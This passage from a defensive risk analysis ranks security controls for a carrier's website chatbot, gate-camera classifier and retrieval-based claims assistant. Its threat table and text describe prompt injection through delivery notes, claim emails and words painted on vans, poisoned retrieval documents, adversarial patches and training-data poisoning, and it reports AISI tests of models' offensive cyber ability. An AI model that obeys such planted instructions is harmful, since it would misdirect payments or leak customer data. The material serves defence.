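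One company can have several roles. The carrier becomes a developer as well as an operator when it fine-tunes an open-weight model, so it can't leave all the developer's duties to the company that published the weights. For the gate cameras, the manufacturer is the developer and the carrier is the operator.

ETSI, the standards body behind the consumer-device standard EN 303 645, has since based its own requirements on the code. It published them as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then developed them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies approve European Standards, which therefore carry more weight than a government's voluntary code. Companies still don't have to follow EN 304 223 unless a law or contract requires it. A buyer can require it in a contract, which should also name the developer, the operator and whoever looks after the data.

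## The three architectures compared, and which controls come first

Many of the threats in OWASP's catalogue don't apply to all of the carrier's systems, and the carrier can quickly rule out the irrelevant ones by using the catalogue's questions. It can then estimate what each remaining threat costs in a year and which controls are worth their price.

### The questions applied to the carrier

System A, the website assistant, uses a generative model that the vendor trains and runs. The carrier doesn't have to guard training data or weights, but it has to check the vendor. Customers can type hostile instructions, and senders can hide them in delivery notes. The system prompt counts as added data, but it has little value to an attacker unless it contains a password. Because the answers appear on a web page, the application has to make any code in them harmless before displaying them. The possible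 harm is small because the assistant can't trigger actions.

System B, the gate camera, classifies images, so it is vulnerable to evasion, and a wrong label can open a gate. The model could already be poisoned when the manufacturer delivers it. Since the carrier runs the cameras, an intruder could also replace the model in one of them. Prompt injection and false documents do not apply because the classifier takes no text or documents as input.

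Almost every threat applies to system C, the claims assistant. Even the question about classification can apply, because OWASP asks it about generative models too. If claims staff used system C to sort claims into "probably genuine" and "suspicious", a fraudster could word a claim so that the model classed it as "probably genuine", without giving the model any instruction. Another question is who can write to the database of chunks. An intruder with that access could change a chunk without changing the original contract, so a person who checked only the contract would find nothing wrong.

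Because the questions cover only AI-specific parts, they omit guessed camera passwords and cover stolen API keys only indirectly, as overuse of the model. The comparison has to include both because both have many known victims.

### Threats by architecture

Each cell in the table shows whether the attack can happen, who could carry it out, and what evidence supports the rating. "Incident" means the attack happened to a real organisation. "Product test" means researchers carried it out on a product in use, and "experiment" means they did so in a test setting. "Reasoning" means the rating is based only on how the system works.

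| Threat | A: vendor API | B: camera | C: fine-tuned model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or key | Yes. Anyone who copies the key. Incidents: Mandiant's cases | Yes. Anyone who can reach the login page. Incident: the South Korean cameras | Yes. Anyone with a staff login or access to an open server. Attempts: Pillar Security's decoys |
| Compromised software or supplier | Yes. Anyone who can poison a package or breach the vendor's suppliers. Incidents: LiteLLM, Mixpanel | Yes. Anyone who reaches the manufacturer's software. Incident: Ultralytics, with no camera known to be affected | Yes. Anyone who can alter a package or the base model. Incident: the Hugging Face breach, with no proof of altered models |
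| Overload or high cost | Yes. Customers and key thieves. Incidents: Mandiant's cases | Yes. Anyone who can flood the camera's network. Reasoning | Yes. Staff, intruders and senders of huge documents. Reasoning |
| Exposed data | Yes. The vendor, its suppliers and anyone who breaches them. Incident: Mixpanel, though without prompts | Yes. Anyone who gets into a camera. Incident: the South Korean cameras | Yes. Staff whose search ignores permissions, or outsiders by email. Product test: EchoLeak |
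| Hostile instructions | Yes. Customers, and senders through delivery notes. Incidents: support chatbots that strangers got to write code | No. Nobody, while the model only classifies. Reasoning | Yes. Any claimant. Product test: EchoLeak |
| Misleading images | No. Nobody, while the input is text. Reasoning | Yes. Anyone with a van and a printer. Product tests: Ma and colleagues' posters | Only if it reads photographs. Claimants. Reasoning |
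| False documents | Barely. Anyone who can edit tracking records. Reasoning | No. Nobody, because it reads none. Reasoning | Yes. Any claimant. Experiment: PoisonedRAG |
| Poisoned training data | Yes. Authors of web pages, or vendor staff. Experiment: Souly and colleagues | Yes. Anyone who supplies or edits photographs. Reasoning | Yes. Employees who edit the training file. Experiment: Souly and colleagues |
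| Copied model | In part. Any customer of the vendor. Product test: Carlini and colleagues | Yes. Anyone who buys or steals a camera. Experiments: the phone-app studies | Yes. Anyone who breaks into the server. Reasoning |
| Withdrawal by the supplier | Yes. The vendor or a government. Incident: Fable 5 | In part. The manufacturer, by ending updates. Reasoning | Unlikely. The carrier already has the weights. Reasoning |
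| Physical tampering | Unlikely. Intruders in the vendor's data centre. Reasoning | Yes. Passers-by. Reasoning | Unlikely. People with access to the server room. Reasoning |

### Threats that all three systems share

Stolen logins, compromised suppliers, overload and exposed data threaten all three systems. Poisoned training data does too, but for systems A and B the carrier depends mostly on the supplier to prevent it.

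The shared threats also have the most documented real incidents. Evidence for threats specific to one architecture, such as misleading images and false documents, comes mostly from researchers, although real attacks of this kind may go unnoticed more often. The carrier should still start with controls that protect all three systems, because one purchase or rule reduces several well-documented risks.

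In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published priorities for computer systems in general that also suit these shared threats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC advises organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and to know what is connected and who owns it. It also advises them to fix vulnerabilities within hours, monitor continuously, practise recovering from an attack, and take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them. At the depot, that last point would apply to a camera whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

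The carrier can keep a waiting period for new software releases and still make urgent fixes within hours if a named employee is allowed to waive the wait after checking that the developer has announced the flaw.

### What each control saves

OWASP advises weighing a control's cost against its effectiveness and the level of the risk. A simple formula does this:

net benefit per year = *f* × *L* × *s* − *c*,

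where *f* is the number of successful attacks a year without the control, *L* is the loss from each attack, *s* is the share of the loss that the control prevents and *c* is the control's yearly cost. All the figures in the table are invented, so they illustrate the method and are no guide to what real attacks cost.

| Threat and control | *f* | *L* | *s* | *c* | Net benefit | Pays if attacks are more frequent than one in |
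|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: planted email; separate searches, source labels and approval of payments | 0.25 | $500,000 | 0.6 | $25,000 | $50,000 | 12 years |
| B: camera takeover; unique passwords and a separate network | 0.2 | $150,000 | 0.7 | $8,000 | $13,000 | 13 years |
| A: stolen key; short-lived keys, spending cap and alerts | 0.3 | $60,000 | 0.8 | $3,000 | $11,400 | 16 years |
| B: patch that opens the gate; second check by radio tag | 0.02 | $400,000 | 0.75 | $2,500 | $3,500 | 120 years |
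| B: patch that opens the gate; adversarial training | 0.02 | $400,000 | 0.3 | $20,000 | −$17,600 | 6 years |

The planted email comes first because a false compensation rule could lead staff to overpay many claims before anyone noticed. A successful patch would also be expensive, but with only one success in 50 years, only a cheap control is worth buying. Adversarial training costs eight times as much as the second check and prevents less than half as much loss.

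Two controls against the same threat prevent less loss together than the sum of what each would prevent alone. With the radio tag in place, the expected loss from patches is $2,000 a year. Adversarial training would prevent 30 per cent of that, or $600, and would still cost $20,000.

The last column gives the frequency at which a control just pays for itself, *f* = *c* / (*L* × *s*), found by setting the net benefit to zero. It doesn't depend on an estimate of *f*. The second check, for example, is worth buying whether a patch would succeed once in 40 years or once in 80, so a manager doesn't need to decide which is right.

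A limited budget can change the order. Each dollar spent on the key controls prevents $4.80 in losses, compared with $3.00 for the claims controls, about $2.60 for the camera passwords and network, and $2.40 for the second check. With $15,000 to spend, the carrier couldn't afford the claims controls, but it could buy the other three for $13,500.

A control near the top of the table may still leave a large risk. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American research organisation MITRE, calls the risk that remains after security measures the residual risk. The carrier would still expect to lose $50,000 a year to planted emails in System C after paying for the controls. With the worthwhile controls in place, the remaining losses from stolen keys, camera takeovers and patches would total $14,600.

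### How permissions change the order

Suppose the camera only alerts a guard, who looks at the van and decides whether to open the gate. A patch would still fool the model, but the loss might fall from $400,000 to $20,000. The second check would then have a net benefit of

0.02 × $20,000 × 0.75 − $2,500 = −$2,200,

so the carrier shouldn't buy it. The camera and its model are exactly the same as before.

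For system C, who can add documents matters just as much. If the store held only signed contracts, an attack using planted text might succeed once in 100 years instead of once in four. The same controls would then cost $22,000 a year more than they saved.

A bigger change comes from letting system A issue refunds. Customers could try to talk the assistant into paying for parcels that had arrived, and successful wording would spread online. If this happened every second year and cost $200,000 each time, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year. The carrier could limit it with ordinary program code on its server. Before any payment, the code would check that the tracking record showed a lost parcel, that the refund didn't exceed the declared value and that nobody had already received one. If these limits prevented 90 per cent of the loss for $5,000 a year, their net benefit would be

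0.5 × $200,000 × 0.9 − $5,000 = $85,000.

That puts them at the top of the list, although system A had the smallest loss per attack in the original table. The vendor, the model and the way the carrier reaches it haven't changed. So permissions can matter more than architecture when the carrier decides what to protect first.

OWASP advises enforcing such limits in the surrounding software, not in the model's instructions. A customer might persuade the model to ignore a line in its system prompt that forbids refunds over $100, but a payment program that enforces the same limit will still reject the refund.

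Architecture still determines which controls the carrier can use. The carrier can restrict refunds in its own software, but it can't retrain the vendor's model to resist persuasion. It may also be unable to add a missing security feature to a camera it has already bought.

### The first five controls for each system

The lists below start with cheap controls against well-documented attacks. They are based on the three systems' original permissions: A only answers questions, B opens the gate, and C advises a claims handler.

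For system A:

1. Keep the API key on the server, and give every application its own key. RAND recommends separate tokens for AI products that outsiders use. If one leaks, the carrier can revoke it without stopping its other applications.
2. Set a daily spending cap in dollars with the vendor, and send the alerts to somebody who is on duty at night, because a thief can run up a large bill within hours.
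3. Let each session read only one customer's parcel records. An injected instruction then has very little to steal. If the assistant gets permission to issue refunds, the server-side limits on them move to first place.
4. Fix the versions of the gateway and its components, as a protection against poisoned releases like LiteLLM's.
5. Remove names and addresses before sending a prompt, so that the vendor never holds them.

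A second model supplier can wait, because customers could find the answer to their most common question on an ordinary tracking page during an outage. A second supplier would be a higher priority if customers depended on the assistant for something a simple page couldn't do.

For system B:

1. Give every camera a random password, and block connections from the public internet. Either measure would have made the South Korean attack much harder.
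2. Open the gate only if the camera and the radio tag agree, and keep it closed if either fails. This works against patches and also against an intruder who controls the camera.
3. Make the gate controller and the depot network reject unknown devices, because anyone outside the fence can reach a camera's cable.
4. Require secure boot, signed updates and a fixed number of years of support in the purchase contract. If the carrier is about to buy new cameras, it should do this first, since it will have little bargaining power afterwards.
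5. Have a guard check unscheduled and night-time arrivals against the day's schedule.

The list excludes adversarial training because it is too expensive at the assumed rate of attacks, and stronger encryption of the model because it mainly protects the manufacturer.

For system C:

1. Show answers as plain text, give the model no tools, and have a person read the contract clause before approving a payment. These limits work even when the model believes a hostile email.
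2. Search only the documents that the user may read. This protects against curious employees as well as stolen staff accounts.
3. Search contracts and emails separately, and label each passage by the route it arrived through, so that staff are less likely to mistake an email for a contract.
4. Allow only the claims application to connect to the model's server, and only the indexing software to write to the database of chunks. RAND also recommends restricting a language model's own access to internal services.
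5. Remove personal details from the fine-tuning data, review every change to it, and test the whole system after each training run.

The handler has to check each claim before approving payment. If a handler approves 100 claims a day by just clicking a button, the carrier pays for the control but gets little of the protection that the table assumes. The carrier could measure how well handlers check claims by adding a few test claims with false rules and counting how many are rejected.

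### Systems that mix architectures

OWASP points out that a single request can pass through a vendor's general-purpose model, a classifier on the organisation's own server and a fine-tuned embedding model. The carrier then needs to combine the relevant columns of the threat table and look for new threats where the models connect.

Suppose the gate camera keeps its van classifier but sends unclear pictures to a vendor's vision-language model. The gate is then exposed to system B's threats and many of system A's. Words painted on a van can act as instructions to the model, the vendor receives pictures of drivers, and an outage can leave vans waiting outside.

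Combining the two systems also creates a threat that neither had alone. If every camera stores the vendor's API key, someone who steals a camera can also gain access to the carrier's account. A server inside the depot should hold the key and forward the pictures. The vendor's model should be able to write a note for the guard but not open the gate, so that if it follows an instruction written on a van, only the note is affected.

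Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into four elements: the environment it runs in, the software platform, the model and the training data. They require every risk to have a control in at least one of the four. Moving the key from the camera to the depot server changes the environment and requires no change to the model or its training data. Checking all four elements for each component can reveal a risk that each supplier expected the other to handle.

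Sharing a model between systems can be just as risky. Kressel and colleagues argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner has to treat the model as sensitive. If the carrier also used system C's fine-tuned model on its public website to save money, it would give customers access to a model trained on other people's claims, even if the website had no connection to the document store.

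The ranking needs a separate row for each such threat. Averaging the figures for systems A and B would miss the key inside the camera, because neither estimate included it.

### Scarce data and linked risks

Frequencies are the weakest figures in the ranking. OWASP lists factors that affect likelihood but gives no rates, and published counts rarely provide them either. Hudson Rock, for example, counted the corporate domains in the stolen LiteLLM data but not the similar companies that escaped, so the carrier can't calculate its own chance of becoming a victim from that count.

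The carrier can't estimate attack rates well from its own history. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate *f*, the probability of *T* years without one is e^(−*fT*). Even at the assumed rate of 0.3 key thefts a year, the carrier would have a 22 per cent chance of going five years without one. Five years without a theft are consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as 0.6 a year, or one theft every 20 months. To show that patches succeed less than once in 50 years, the carrier would need 150 years without a successful one. An insurer that covered 150 similar carriers could learn as much in one year if the carriers reported their losses honestly.

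Errors in the frequencies can change the decision. If every frequency in the table were a third as high, the key controls would still gain $1,800 a year, and the claims controls would break even. The camera passwords and network would lose $1,000 a year, and the second check $500. The planted email would no longer rank first.

The losses are uncertain too. A stolen camera recording could lead to a small repair bill or a lawsuit, and a single average hides the difference. The carrier should at least calculate each row with a low and a high loss estimate. It can then adopt the controls that save more than they cost under both estimates and spend its research time on the others.

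The formula also treats each threat separately, but one break-in can affect several systems. The LiteLLM malware collected many kinds of credentials from each machine, so an infected server that held both the API key and the camera passwords could expose them together. Suppose a key theft has a 30 per cent chance in any year and a camera takeover has a 20 per cent chance. If the two are independent, both happen in 6 per cent of years. If every camera takeover comes with a stolen key, both happen in 20 per cent of years. The average loss is $48,000 a year either way, but in the second case the carrier is more than three times as likely to lose $210,000 in one year. A small company that couldn't survive such a year should spend more on security than the average loss justifies.

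A control that reduces losses from several linked threats can also be worth more than any single row shows. Suppose locking software versions costs $4,000 a year and prevents a tenth of the losses from both stolen keys and camera takeovers. It would save $1,800 on stolen keys and $3,000 on camera takeovers. Neither saving alone would justify the cost, but together they exceed it by $800.

### How attackers' AI tools date an estimate

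Even a good estimate of frequency can become outdated within months, because AI models are getting better at breaking into computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

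AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

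The price of an attack may matter more to a small company than its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If an attack at that price had a 1 per cent chance of success against a real company, the attacker would profit on average whenever a success brought in more than $16,800. AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to attack an easier simulated network. At an assumed $100 an hour and the same odds, a success would have to bring in more than $200,000. A parcel carrier that was once too small to interest a skilled attacker may now be worth attacking.

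The test doesn't show that such an attack would work on the carrier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no logins. An intruder who plugged a laptop into a gate camera's cable on a poorly separated network would have similar access.

Criminals without access to an unrestricted version of these models could use open-weight ones, whose safeguards they can remove. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The gap may be larger for the newest abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's AI testing centre,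 found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models could reach comparable abilities in 2027.

Test results can't be converted into a number of attacks per year. A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily cause twice as many break-ins. But some attacks are already happening. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

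AI tools will probably raise some of the carrier's risks more than others. They can search for leaked keys, attack cameras over a network and write hundreds of different claims emails, but a thief with a patch still has to drive a van to the gate and risk arrest. If the rates of the three remote attacks doubled and nothing else changed, the net benefits would rise to $25,800 for the key controls, $34,000 for the camera passwords and network, and $125,000 for the claims controls.

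Better attackers may also get past more controls. Suppose camera takeovers became twice as frequent and the present measures prevented 40 per cent of the loss instead of 70. The measures' net benefit would rise from $13,000 to $16,000, even though the expected remaining loss would rise from $9,000 to $36,000 a year. The carrier therefore has to watch the remaining loss as well as the net benefit.

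NCSC's post on the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Engadget reports that the agency advises treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A yearly review would be too slow for the remote attacks, so the carrier could recalculate those rows every three months and after any major test result or incident. A yearly check would probably be enough for the patch attack. Patches would have to succeed about eight times as often as the carrier assumed for adversarial training to pay for itself. A small rise in the estimate wouldn't change the decision about training, but letting the camera open the gate to a more valuable warehouse might.
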